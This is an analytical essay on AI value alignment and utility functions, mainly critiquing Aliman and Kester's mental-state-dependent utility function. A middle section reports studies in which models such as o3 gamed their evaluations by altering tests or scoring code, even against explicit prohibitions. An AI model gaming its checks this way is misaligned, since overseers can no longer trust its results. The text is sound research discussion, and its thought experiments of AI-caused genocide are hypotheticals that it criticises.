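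| | Would a powerful AI know what its makers meant? | Would that be enough to make it comply? | Would it maximise an explicit utility function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosemore | Yes | Yes, if it is coherent | Not for long, because it would redesign itself |
| Goertzel | His case does not depend on this | His case does not depend on this | Only under some designs |
| Bensinger and Yudkowsky | Yes | No, unless its goals already refer to what they meant | Their argument assumes so |
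| Aliman and Kester | Not necessarily | They do not discuss this | Yes, one that a society writes and revises |

Bensinger and Yudkowsky have the stronger argument about a maximiser with a fixed formula. Such a machine uses its knowledge of people to predict outcomes and the formula to rank them, so better knowledge of people only makes it better at finding outcomes that score highly. Goertzel's scepticism about whether anyone will build such a machine is still reasonable. Most of this debate took place before any system could hold a conversation about happiness, and some of the claims can now be tested.

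### What language models understand

Large language models learn from large amounts of human writing. If you ask one how to make people happy, it will talk about friendship, health and worthwhile work. If you ask about doing this with electrodes, it will explain why most people would object. Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, already followed what its users intended rather than what they literally wrote, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

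Barnett says that MIRI's researchers never predicted that AI would fail to understand people. His complaint is about a step between understanding human values and caring about them, in which someone must specify a function that rates how good any outcome is, in a form that people can inspect and use. He recalls MIRI's researchers describing this step as hard too. A machine that understood human values might still lie about them or keep quiet, but GPT-4 would give its judgements when asked. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good or bad, and to treat its answers as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that the model cared about maximising that function.

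To write a moral utility function, Bostrom's programmer had to define happiness in code, but a programmer today could have a language model score each outcome. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language this well so early.

Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand that the model judge better than an ordinary person. That seems right if the model is giving advice, but more doubtful if a maximiser uses the model's answers as its utility function, because the maximiser will search all the outcomes it can reach for the one with the highest score. An ordinary person's judgement is good enough for ordinary life, where nobody searches billions of strange possibilities for the ones she gets wrong. Hibbard's recogniser of happy faces had the same weakness, and a much better recogniser would have fewer errors to find, but probably still some.

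### Models that exploit the scoring rule

Language models also provide evidence on whether a system that understands an instruction will follow it. METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, had tested its tasks on people and AI agents to make sure that the instructions were clear and that cheating was difficult. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that the newest models still often raised their scores by altering the tests or the scoring code, or by getting hold of the answer that the task used to check their work.

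METR's most detailed figures are for o3, an OpenAI model. On HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs, though METR may have missed some cases. On RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, or in roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, it did so at some point in every run. METR suggests several possible reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, or the software that connected the model to them may have affected the rate. METR noticed similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

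These rates don't show whether o3 understood that the exploits were unwanted. A small experiment published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, addresses that question more directly. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project gave o3 a RE-Bench task about optimising a training program and had a language model judge whether it cheated. It cheated in all ten runs. The participant then stated explicitly that o3 had to do the training and could not copy a reference model, but this did not help. When the participant also warned that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in three runs out of ten.

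Ten runs on one task is a tiny sample, although a drop from ten to three would rarely happen by luck. The participant called the warning effective but brittle and could not say what general principle lay behind it. Still, the results are hard to explain as a misunderstanding. o3 copied even when the clearer instructions forbade it. The warning added no information about which actions counted as cheating, yet o3's behaviour changed, so it could apparently already recognise them.

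This is a difficulty for Loosemore's argument. A language model is a neural network with no explicit statement of its goal, so it resembles his swarm much more than his rigid logical machine. He expected systems of this kind to take account of context and of what their makers meant. Language models can and mostly do, but o3 could also disregard its makers' stated wishes when that would raise its score. Goertzel's position fits the evidence better, because he allowed that a machine that learns its values from experience might learn the wrong ones.

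The most likely explanation is how these models are trained. Developers train models like o3 partly by reinforcement learning, so if an exploit earned a reward during training, the model became more likely to try similar exploits later. This process would not have removed what the model had learned about honesty and cheating from human writing. A model can therefore explain why an exploit is wrong and still have a strong tendency to use it.

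The model o3 has no written utility function, moral or otherwise, and nobody has shown that it ranks its options by expected score, so treating it as a small-scale version of Bostrom's superintelligence would be a mistake. METR detected no exploit in more than 99% of the HCAST runs, though some of those tasks may have offered no opportunity for one. A maximiser would use an exploit whenever it expected a higher score as a result. If disqualification lowered the score, it would respond to a threat of disqualification by looking for a way to cheat without being caught. So the seven apparently honest runs are weak evidence that o3 respects rules, and the ten dishonest runs are weak evidence that it maximises anything.

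METR's remark about the visible scoring function may matter more for moral utility functions, because a maximiser with an explicit formula always has access to all of it. If o3 exploited the scoring function so often because it could read the code, then giving a machine morality as a formula could invite the same behaviour. But METR offers this as one of several explanations, and its comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

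### Aliman's safety paradox

In her 2020 thesis, Aliman discusses how understanding relates to control and divides systems into two types. Type II systems, like people, can consciously create and understand explanatory knowledge, while Type I systems cannot. In her view, every AI that existed in 2020 was Type I, but no law of physics rules out a Type II machine.

Aliman derives what she calls the AI safety paradox from this division. People can build Type I systems that are controllable and predictable, but those systems will not understand human morality well enough. People and a Type II system might come to share values by working out new ones together, but then nobody could predict what the system would do. She figuratively calls value alignment and control "conjugate" requirements, a term from physics for pairs of quantities such as position and momentum, where the more precisely one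 is fixed, the less precisely the other can be.

The second half is somewhat plausible. A being that can think of new moral reasons may reach conclusions that its teachers did not foresee, as children regularly do. But the comparison with physics suggests a strict law, whereas unpredictability comes in degrees. You may be unable to guess what a thoughtful friend will say about a difficult case and still be quite sure that she won't poison you. For safety, being able to rule out terrible actions matters more than being able to predict every action.

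The first half is less convincing now. People disagree about whether language models consciously understand anything, but an AI could interpret a moral goal sensibly without being conscious. If Barnett is right about GPT-4, a machine can make moral judgements about as well as an ordinary person, at least in familiar cases. Aliman could reply that this is imitation and will fail in unfamiliar cases, which are the ones a powerful optimiser would bring about. That is possible, but her claim then depends on how much understanding is "sufficient", and she would need to say how to test for it.

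The control that Aliman attributes to Type I systems is less reliable than she suggested, since neither METR's precautions nor an explicit prohibition kept o3 from cheating. This doesn't confirm the paradox, because o3's understanding of morality probably wasn't what made it hard to control. A reward that omitted part of what the developers wanted would have the same effect on a system with no moral understanding.

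When Aliman and Kester proposed their framework in 2019, they feared that an AI would lack the context to interpret a moral goal. That fear is less pressing now, but the case for getting the goal right still holds, because a system that understands what people care about also needs an objective that gives those things weight. Aliman and Kester think designers have been leaving the people who do the judging out of that objective.

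## The argument that the evaluators were left out

Aliman and Kester start from four familiar examples: the paralysed smiles, the pleasure electrodes, and Yampolskiy's two ways of making all people happy, by killing them or by lobotomising them. They find two mistakes. The people who set the goal specified only happiness, which isn't all they wanted. They also scored possible futures as detached observers, then condemned the highest-scoring one from their actual perspective. Aliman and Kester call this detached scoring the perspectival fallacy of utility assignment, and most of the case for their remedy depends on it.

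### A better goal than happiness

Correcting the goal is the easier job. Aliman and Kester quote the psychologists Ed Diener and Robert Biswas-Diener, who wrote that "people need to be happy for the right reasons", and suggest aiming instead at well-being as measured by PERMA. Its five elements are positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Frozen smiles, electrodes and lobotomies all score badly on this measure because none gives people friends or worthwhile work.

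How much protection this gives depends on how the designers combine the elements. Suppose they score each one from 0 to 10 and add up the scores. A good ordinary life, with 7 on everything, gets 35. The electrodes get only 10, all of it from positive emotion. But if the designers forget to cap positive emotion, an AI that can push it to 40 will choose the electrodes. Requiring at least 5 on every element before anyone counts as flourishing would also prevent this. Aliman and Kester don't choose a rule, but their point holds under any sensible one.

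PERMA measures how well a person's life is going, so it doesn't measure whether anyone is missing. Aliman and Kester therefore don't list killing everyone among the examples it blocks, and they add two examples to show this gap. In both, the goal is to make all people flourish, meaning that everyone has a high level of well-being in the psychological sense. An AI could meet this goal by killing all people, since nobody would be left who fails to flourish. Or it could secretly commit genocide until the few people left in future generations, who know nothing about it, all flourish.

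The genocide is the more disturbing example because the survivors need no drugs or electrodes. They have real friends and do work that matters to them. The killing presumably has to be secret because people who knew about it would grieve or be terrified. It would take generations because anyone who remembers the victims is unlikely to flourish.

### Scoring from a distance

Aliman and Kester argue that the people who write such a goal treat themselves as remote observers. These writers score each plan by how well future people will be doing and ignore how imagining the plan affects their own minds. They then call the highest-scoring plan perverse, which is an emotional word.

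The idea first appeared in Aliman and Kester's *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*, which argues that people who want to govern AI will have to state their ethical views in quantitative form. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) gives the clearest definition. The fallacy is to restrict a utility function to outcomes, leave out the feelings of one's own current self, and later describe the resulting ranking with words like "repugnant" or "perverse".

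"Fallacy" is a strong word for this. Suppose a woman asks a letting agent for the largest flat she can afford. He finds one above a nightclub, and she hates it. She left something out of her instructions, but hating a flat that fits them isn't an error in reasoning. She could have mentioned noise, or she could have told the agent to consider how she would feel about living there. Either instruction would have ruled out the flat, so Aliman and Kester need a reason for preferring the one about feelings.

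Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. People call the mass killing and the secret genocide perverse because of how they react now, when they imagine them.
2. The utility function that recommends these plans contains no trace of that reaction.
3. A utility function that contained the reaction would rank both plans low.
4. So the utility function of a powerful AI should contain the reaction.

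### What the word "perverse" reports

To support the claim about reactions, Aliman and Kester draw on the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who holds that no human decision is free of affect, the background sense of feeling pleasant or unpleasant, calm or stirred up. On this view, a moral judgement can occur without an emotion such as anger, but never without affect. They also use the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people find an act more immoral the more they see an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. In one of Schein and Gray's studies, the time people took to call an act immoral predicted the time they took to call it harmful.

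If all of this is correct, a feeling accompanies every moral judgement, but the judgement may still be about something other than that feeling. A doctor can't find a fracture on an X-ray without activity in the visual parts of her brain, yet her report is about the bone. Schein and Gray's theory fits this reading rather well, since according to the theory, people perceive harm to a victim.

The secret genocide is a good test. Suppose the victims die painlessly in their sleep and the survivors never find out. Nobody in that world is ever upset, but most people would still say the AI had wronged those it killed. Aliman and Kester can answer that the people imagining the plan now do mind, and that these are the evaluators they mean.

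This answer works only if the evaluators object to the plan. Suppose a government spends thirty years teaching its citizens that such a genocide would be sensible, and those citizens then write the AI's goal. They mildly approve of the plan, so if calling a plan perverse only reports the evaluators' reaction, they have no grounds for calling this one perverse. But someone who thinks genocide is wrong doesn't think better propaganda would have made it acceptable.

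Aliman and Kester are partly right about the term "perverse instantiation", however, because whether it applies to a result depends on whether the people who set the goal would reject that result as a way of meeting it. If the indoctrinated citizens really meant to include genocide, their AI commits an atrocity but not a perverse instantiation. Still, strong feelings are only a rough guide to what people meant. The village council could reject the eviction plan without being upset by it, while the bullfighting enthusiasts were furious about a result that probably did meet their goal.

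### Correcting the reaction first

Some philosophers think that value depends on reactions, and they have long worked on the propaganda problem. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell 2018) gives the general form of their view: a thing is morally valuable if and only if, and because, it produces a certain reaction in a certain observer. What counts as valuable then depends almost entirely on the choice of observer, and these philosophers rarely choose an ordinary person in ordinary conditions.

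Roderick Firth's ideal observer, from 1951, is the best known. The observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine them all, has no personal interests or passions that would favour anyone, is consistent, and is otherwise human. If such an observer would condemn the secret genocide, it is wrong. Neither the survivors' ignorance nor the citizens' indoctrination matters, because the observer shares neither. Firth considered adding love and compassion but decided against it, unlike Aliman and Kester, who want more feeling in the function. He thought that these traits might make someone a better person but not a better judge, because they help a judge only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, which his observer already has.

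Campbell wants a different observer, one who is properly informed, rational and benevolent, with no more psychology than these traits require. A benevolent observer, in this sense, cares impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. Campbell's theory leads to a form of utilitarianism. It also implies that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller and much happier one, which Campbell thinks we should accept. Aliman and Kester use the same conclusion as an example of what goes wrong when a function leaves out the evaluator. So a function can depend entirely on an evaluator's reactions and still give the rankings they object to, if that evaluator is Campbell's observer.

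In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) takes the observers to be "we" and holds that values are exactly those things that we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. He says a theory of this kind has to settle what valuing is, what sorts of things people can value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the connection between values and dispositions is necessary. Lewis denies that his theory makes different things valuable whenever people have different dispositions, but admits that "it comes too close for comfort", a worry that the example of the indoctrinated citizens illustrates.

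Michael Smith, who contributed to the same symposium as Lewis, is stricter about what counts as a corrected reaction. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he holds that an act is right if the person acting would desire to do it after reasoning from valid principles. One possible principle is that an act that would relieve someone's pain is desirable, other things being equal. On this view, a person unmoved by genocide is making a mistake, much like someone who ignores the evidence for a belief, so her approval doesn't make the plan right. Smith concedes that if no valid principles of this kind exist, every claim that an act is right is strictly speaking false, unless we revise our idea of rightness.

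The best-known proposal of this sort in AI is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. The AI would aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured together as a society. It would act on these idealised wishes only where they agree. The aim is to leave room for moral growth, so that a powerful machine doesn't make today's mistakes permanent. But nobody has the idealised wishes yet, so the AI has to work them out, and people can't check the answer just by asking themselves what they want. Bostrom also points out that somebody must decide whose wishes to extrapolate. If only humans are included, animals and digital minds have to rely on human generosity.

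Aliman and Kester don't use raw reactions either. They know that people are bad at predicting how they will feel about a future event, so they suggest letting evaluators experience it beforehand in a simulation, such as virtual reality. They also want society to update the utility function regularly.

| | Whose reactions or wishes count | What the proposal corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Firth | An imaginary observer's | Ignorance, weak imagination, self-interest, passion, inconsistency |
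| Campbell | An imaginary benevolent observer's | Ignorance, irrationality, lack of concern for others |
| Lewis | Ours, under ideal conditions | Whatever keeps conditions from being ideal |
| Smith | Those of the person acting | Bad reasoning about what is desirable |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Those of humanity as it might become | Ignorance, slow thinking, unwanted traits, immaturity as a society |
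| Aliman and Kester | Those of a society's present members | Wrong predictions about how a future would feel |

Aliman and Kester make a more modest correction than Firth or Smith does. A cruel man who tries a simulated massacre and enjoys it has made no wrong prediction for them to correct. Firth's observer would overrule him, and Smith would say he had reasoned badly, but Aliman and Kester could only hope that other evaluators outvote him.

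### Whether the reaction is missing, and whether it would help

The flourishing function does include some reactions. If the survivors learned about the genocide, their grief would lower the score, so the AI has a reason to hide it from them. But it leaves out the reaction of people who hear the whole plan before it starts. This is a point in favour of Aliman and Kester. An AI can improve its score by keeping secrets if only later distress counts, but hiding the genocide from the survivors gains it nothing if the score comes from a reaction to the full plan.

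It is less obvious that adding this reaction would push the genocide to the bottom of the ranking. Aliman and Kester propose giving people a simulated first-person experience of future states of the world. But all the survivors flourish, so an evaluator who experiences only a survivor's life may give it the highest rating. She will be horrified only if she also sees or hears about the killings. Aliman and Kester can reply that they want her to judge the whole transition, killings included. That would solve the problem, but it would then be unclear whether her reaction or the information about the killings puts the genocide at the bottom.

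The wording of the plan may matter too. Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, mention evidence that people tend to judge a moral event with more detachment when they hear about it in a second language. Reading a plan in a second language probably wouldn't change an evaluator's horror at a genocide, but it might change her reaction to a less extreme plan.

A designer who adds a term for the reaction also has to give it enough weight. On the island, killing three people produced an average happiness of 9, and education produced 6.5. Suppose the islanders' horror at the killings counts as −10 and they feel neutral about education. If the designer multiplies the reaction by 0.2, the killings score 9 − 2 = 7, which is still higher than education. Education scores higher only if the weight is more than 0.25. Aliman and Kester avoid this problem in their basic version by taking the entire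 score from the evaluator's mental state. The islanders' happiness then counts only as far as the evaluators care about it.

### A function that counts killings

Even if the claims about reactions are all true, it doesn't follow that the function should contain them, because other additions would exclude the same plans. The island's designers made killing unattractive by scoring each dead person as 0, without considering how anybody felt. The same repair seems to work for the flourishing goal. If everyone alive today has to flourish, and dead people don't flourish, then killing everybody fails completely, even if it's done in secret.

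But the slow genocide exposes a flaw in this repair. In 200 years, everyone alive today will be dead whatever the AI does. A function that evaluates only that date gives them all 0 under every plan, so it scores genocide the same as death from old age. The designers need to penalise killing rather than death, which means comparing what happens to people under a plan with what would have happened to them otherwise.

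Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) study utilities that make such comparisons. A counterfactual utility scores a decision by both its actual outcome and the outcomes other decisions would have produced, so it can place special weight on avoiding harm. Suppose 1,000 people have an average flourishing of 6, and an AI could secretly kill 900 of them and leave 100 with an average of 9. The designers subtract 10 times the proportion of people the plan kills who would otherwise have lived. Killing the 900 now scores 9 − 10 × 0.9 = 0, compared with 6 for leaving everyone alone. Deaths from old age carry no penalty because they would have happened anyway. This function isn't perfect, since an AI could still sterilise people, but it excludes mass murder without measuring anyone's reactions.

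Aliman and Kester themselves allow an even simpler solution, in which a society imposes legal rules and norms on the AI's actions as constraints on the utility function. A constraint against killing people would rule out both of their flourishing examples.

They could reply that designers only think of counting killings because plans that involve killing horrify them. Each repair responds to a horror somebody has already felt, while a maximiser finds plans nobody has yet imagined. A function that includes the reaction itself might cover those plans too. The woman who tells her letting agent to avoid noise may next get a quiet flat with no windows, whereas an agent who could predict her feelings would reject both that flat and the noisy one.

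This argument seems to me too good for a theory of AI goals to ignore, and it doesn't depend on the idea of a fallacy. But it doesn't settle whether people's reactions belong inside the utility function or in the process of designing it. Designers could show people many plans, note which ones appal them, and rewrite the function until it stops recommending such plans. The reactions would then shape the function without being an input to it. However, people can react only to the plans they have seen. Putting the reactions inside the function covers more plans, but it also gives a maximiser a reason to manipulate the people who react.

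### What a society wants and what is right

Aliman and Kester would say that much of this criticism doesn't apply to their framework, augmented utilitarianism, because they aren't offering a theory of right and wrong. They insist that the framework is non-normative. They say it identifies what a society "should want" an agent to do if that society wants to maximise expected utility. By 2022, they were describing it as an "empty structured scaffold" that users fill with moral parameters they choose. They also distinguish what people think they ought to do from what they want an AI to do. Someone may believe that she ought to give half her income to the poor and still not want her household AI to transfer the money.

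If the framework is only descriptive, it doesn't matter whether "perverse" refers to a feeling or a moral wrong. A society that abhors the secret genocide doesn't want its AI to carry it out, and that is reason enough to keep the AI from doing so. This is a sensible position for engineers, who have to decide how a self-driving car should behave before philosophers settle on a moral theory. People who will never agree on a theory may still agree on how the car should behave.

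But the "should" in the argument's conclusion now means only that a society should include its reactions if it wants an AI that respects them. Aliman and Kester consider this almost trivial. They say that a function that doesn't violate people's moral intuitions has to be a model of those intuitions. They appeal to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem in cybernetics, the study of control systems, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yet a constraint against killing can respect people's intuitions about killing without modelling them, just as a lock keeps burglars out without modelling burglars.

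The descriptive reply is harder to accept when a society wants something terrible. Free citizens in a slave-owning society may feel comfortable about a plan to extend slavery, especially if slaves don't count as evaluators. The plan would rank highly in an accurate description of what these citizens want. The philosopher William D'Alessandro distinguishes the goal of advanced AI behaving morally, which means following appropriate ethical norms, from the goal of it behaving safely, which means not unduly harming or endangering humans. An AI that carried out this plan would achieve neither goal, even though it would be doing what its evaluators want.

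Aliman and Kester call slavery unethical when they discuss whether people could control a conscious AI. But their framework is an empty scaffold, so it contains that judgement only if its users put it there. Regular updates would help if the users' views improved, and Aliman and Kester hope for society-wide "ethical enhancement". If enhancement means only that people prefer their new utility function to their old one, a society that gradually came to accept genocide would count as enhanced. If it means that the new function is morally better, the framework is no longer purely descriptive.

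It isn't entirely neutral in practice either. Aliman and Kester flag classical utilitarian functions as problematic for high-stakes AI because theorems show conflicts between plausible conditions on ranking populations. They regard this as a safety warning about formal inconsistency, but a society of convinced utilitarians who were told they couldn't have the function they wanted might reasonably regard it as a moral objection.

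Evolution gives another reason to hesitate before copying people's reactions into a machine. Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the claim that natural selection shaped our moral reactions because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were correct. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that such arguments challenge even the way researchers pose the problem of aligning AI with human values. A purely descriptive framework can be applied without answering this challenge, since it only records what the reactions are. But people who came to see their indifference to distant strangers as a relic of life in small groups might want their AI to disregard that indifference, and a description of their present reactions would then poorly reflect what they want.

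A single number may also leave out important information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the assumption that human preferences adequately represent human values, because preferences leave out the rich meaning of those values and a single utility scale ignores the possibility that some values can't be measured against each other. Scoring evaluators' reactions raises the same problem. Two evaluators may both give a plan 2 out of 10, one because it is degrading and the other because it is dull. An AI that receives only the number can't tell which to avoid next time.

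## The mental-state-dependent utility function

Aliman and Kester turn their diagnosis into a formula that differs from an outcome-only utility function in two ways. Its input includes how the outcome came about, and its value depends on the mental state of the person judging. A designer could make either change without the other.

### Adding the route to the outcome

Suppose the village ends up with 70 residents, all with clean water, and 30 empty houses. The AI may have evicted the other 30 people, or it may have helped them move to the coast, as they had wanted to do for years. If the council's description of the outcome covers only the village, s′ is the same in both cases, so any formula for U(s′) gives them the same score.

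A function of the whole transition, U(s, a, s′), also takes the starting state and the action as inputs, so it can score the eviction lower than the move to the coast. But somebody still has to write a formula that does this. If the council's U(s, a, s′) counted only clean taps, the council would be no better off.

Engineers who train AI by reinforcement learning write reward functions in both forms. Aliman and Kester argue that designers of ethical functions for advanced AI in critical fields don't have this choice, because U(s′) might be unsafe. They also cite research on procedural utility, which found that people in many economic and social settings care about how a result came about as well as the result. For example, a candidate who loses a rigged election has more reason to complain than one who loses a fair election, even though the result is the same.

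A philosopher might reply that the route can be made part of the outcome, so that U(s′) can penalise the eviction if s′ includes a record of it. Philosophers call this "consequentialising" a moral theory, and Aliman and Kester say in a footnote that they aren't attempting it. Mathematically, though, U(s′) and U(s, a, s′) are equivalent once the outcome contains a complete record of the starting state and the action. Writing U(s, a, s′) is still useful in practice because designers working on a formula about clean water might otherwise not think to keep that record.

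### Adding the evaluator

The full formula is:

Uₓ(s, a, s′) = vₓ(mₓ((s, a, s′), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ))

The function is easiest to read from the inside out. Suppose the evaluator is Ruth, a village council member considering the eviction plan.

| Symbol | Meaning | Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| x | The evaluator | Ruth |
| (s, a, s′) | The transition she is judging | The AI evicts 30 residents and everyone left has clean water |
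| Bₓ | Signals from inside her body | She is rested but hungry |
| Pₓ | Her prior experience | A landlord evicted her family when she was nine |
| Eₓ | What her senses take in from her surroundings | A quiet, warm council room |
| mₓ | The function that turns all of this into a mental state | She feels dread as she pictures the families leaving |
| vₓ | The function that turns her mental state into a number | −8 |

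The AI uses Ruth's scores to calculate expected utility, so their sizes matter as well as their order. Suppose Ruth gives 7 to a well that works, −3 to a well that fails, and 4 to the water truck. If drilling succeeds 80% of the time, its expected utility is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−3) = 5. This is more than the truck's 4, so a maximiser using Ruth's scores would choose to drill. It would rank the eviction last.

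For simplicity, Aliman and Kester assume that B, P and E don't change while an evaluator assigns her scores. Without an assumption like this, Ruth might rate the truck below the well only because she heard about the truck just before lunch.

The assumption can't be literally true. Ruth's dread probably includes a faster heartbeat, so judging the eviction changes B. She then remembers the eviction plan, so P has changed by the time she considers the truck. If she learns about each plan by watching a film of it, as Aliman and Kester suggest, the film is part of what her senses take in, so the transition reaches her through E. The assumption is more reasonable if B, P and E describe Ruth just before she hears each plan, and if she starts from roughly the same condition every time. The assumption also sets aside the possibility that the AI changes B, P or E on purpose, which would be a much bigger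 problem than the changes caused by eating lunch.

Moral opinions also change over the years, so strictly speaking the function needs time as another input. Aliman and Kester write this version as Uₓ((s, a, s′), t), but then drop the t and propose that society update the function at regular intervals, much as it holds elections.

The formula barely constrains v. Aliman and Kester describe it only as a scientifically determined transformation that the evaluator chooses, and they call the equation naive and simplified. Suppose Ruth's colleague Tom is a convinced utilitarian who judges each plan by adding up the happiness in its outcome, and his v returns the total he has in mind. Unless he makes arithmetic mistakes, his Uₓ ranks plans exactly as classical utilitarianism does. Mental-state dependence therefore excludes perverse results only if the evaluators react badly to them and v reflects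 that reaction. Aliman and Kester expect both, largely because of two psychological theories about how people make moral judgements.

### Constructed emotion

B, P and E come from Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. As Aliman and Kester explain it, the brain evolved mainly for allostasis, which means anticipating the body's needs. To do this, it interprets signals from the body in light of its surroundings and past experience, and constructs mental states in the process. For example, the brain might interpret a racing heart as fear on a dark street and as excitement at a concert.

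Barrett and her colleagues reject the older triune brain model, in which a reptilian layer lies beneath an emotional layer, and a rational layer on top controls both with difficulty. In their theory, people experience emotion when the brain focuses on bodily changes and cognition when it focuses on thoughts, with affect present in both cases. If a moral judgement is a mental state of this kind, it depends on B, P and E, as in the formula.

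Barrett's theory is controversial. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, held that mammals inherit distinct emotional systems deep in the brain, including ones for rage and fear, and that stimulating them electrically produces the matching behaviour. Ralph Adolphs, another neuroscientist, has argued that researchers should distinguish an emotional state from the conscious experience of it and from the concept a person applies to it.

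Neither criticism seriously weakens the formula. Panksepp also gave feelings a central role, and an inherited fear system still responds to the body, the surroundings and past experience. But Adolphs's distinction raises the practical question of whether v should measure Ruth's pulse or the dread she reports, since the two might not match.

A bigger problem with the step from the theory to the formula is that a function that predicts moral judgements may not need an affect term, even if affect is part of every moral judgement. Every judgement also requires oxygen, but a utility function doesn't need an oxygen term, because ordinary changes in oxygen don't change people's verdicts. Ruth's husband can predict that she will hate the eviction plan without measuring her pulse. The case for including B depends on how much it changes her score once the plan and her past are known, and Barrett's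 theory doesn't specify that.

The answer might not give us a reason to include B anyway. If hunger moves Ruth's score for the eviction from −8 to −7, leaving B out makes little difference. If hunger moves her score to 2, B has a large effect, but Ruth would probably want the AI to ignore her hunger and ask again after she has eaten.

### Agents and victims

Schein and Gray's dyadic theory of morality is better evidence for scoring the transition. In this theory, the mental template for a wrong is an intentional agent acting on a vulnerable "patient". According to Aliman and Kester, the theory attributes an act's perceived immorality to a broken norm, negative affect and, above all, perceived harm. A utility function that scores only outcomes can include what happened to the patient, but it can't represent the agent or the act separately.

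The theory also gives the evaluator a role, because it concerns harm as she perceives it. Tom may see an eviction as an inconvenience, while Ruth sees vulnerable people losing their homes. Their perceptions can change as they talk. Schein and Gray describe a "dyadic loop", in which discussion makes people see more harm in an act and so condemn it more, which polarises opinion over time.

The main objection is that people also condemn acts that harm nobody. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt used a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and with contraception, and are both glad they did. Many people insisted that this was wrong but couldn't give a reason that fitted the story. Schein and Gray can reply that these people perceive harm even though the story rules it out. But if anyone who condemns an act is assumed to perceive harm in it, the theory becomes very hard to test.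 The reaction times that link judging an act immoral with judging it harmful don't settle this either, since people might decide that an act is wrong and then look for a victim.

Newer theories give harm a smaller role, including two that Aliman and Kester cite in their 2022 chapter. Veljko Dubljević and colleagues published the Agents, Deeds and Consequences model in 2018 and supported it with experiments. In this model, a moral judgement combines intuitions about the person acting, the act and its results. McHugh and colleagues proposed in 2021 that moral judgement is a kind of categorisation. On their account, people learn to categorise events as "wrong" using the same mental processes they use for any other category, and these processes aren't limited to detecting harm.

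Both alternatives lend support to the formula, whose inputs could be right even if Aliman and Kester are wrong about harm. The 2018 model supports scoring the whole transition without assuming that all wrongs are harms, and the 2021 theory makes judgements depend on the person judging.

The dyadic theory is also limited because it explains condemnation, whereas a utility function also has to rank good plans against better ones. Aliman and Kester add a positive version of the template, in which an agent promotes a patient's well-being. This addition is their own proposal, and evidence about how people recognise wrongs doesn't support it.

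### The law of requisite variety

Aliman and Kester also appeal to cybernetics. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of the field, observed that a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the different things that can go wrong. The reference page *The Law of Requisite Variety* states this as an inequality:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) is the variety that remains in the results. K is the variety the system absorbs without help. If we measure variety in bits, each doubling of the number of possibilities adds one bit.

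Suppose a pump can develop eight different faults (3 bits), the engineer has two repairs (1 bit), and the pump absorbs nothing. Then V(E) is at least 2 bits, so the water pressure will still take at least four different values. The same repair gives a different pressure for each fault, so two repairs can't bring all eight faults to the same pressure.

Aliman and Kester apply this to an attacker who knows what people find unethical and looks for cases that a utility function gets wrong. The attacker's cases are the disturbances, and the function has to give them scores that match people's judgements. If the function leaves out something that affects those judgements, the attacker can construct a case in which the omission makes the score wrong. Aliman and Kester conclude that the function needs more variety, which designers can supply by encoding more relevant knowledge, including knowledge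 about affect.

This is a good argument against U(s′) in the village. People judge the eviction and the move to the coast differently, but both have the same s′, so the function must get at least one of them wrong. The function can give many different scores, since the percentage of people with clean water can take many values, but it never receives the information that distinguishes the two cases. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) quotes Ashby making this point, that a system's "capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel for variety".

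The law gives less support for including the evaluator's mental state. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, point out that two states of the environment count as different only if they require different responses. The case for including the evaluator therefore depends on whether people judge the same transition differently and the function has to match each of them. People often do judge differently. Aliman and Kester cite the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people in many countries whom a self-driving car should spare and found substantial cultural variation.

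That justifies the subscript x, but not B, P and E. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the example of an education policy determined entirely at the national level, which can't serve towns with different needs. Each town needs a policy that suits it, but choosing one doesn't require physiological measurements of anyone there. In the same way, a function could match Ruth and Tom by storing a separate list of rules for each, without referring to their mental states.

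Even a function with enough variety can give the wrong scores. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe meeting Ashby's law as necessary but not sufficient, because a system that can respond differently to every situation may still respond badly. Aliman and Kester illustrate the law with a diagram from Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam's *Special Operations Forces* (2016), in which a system with only three responses faces four disturbances. Norman and Bar-Yam also warn that variety alone isn't enough for good control, because the scale of the responses matters too.

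### The good regulator theorem

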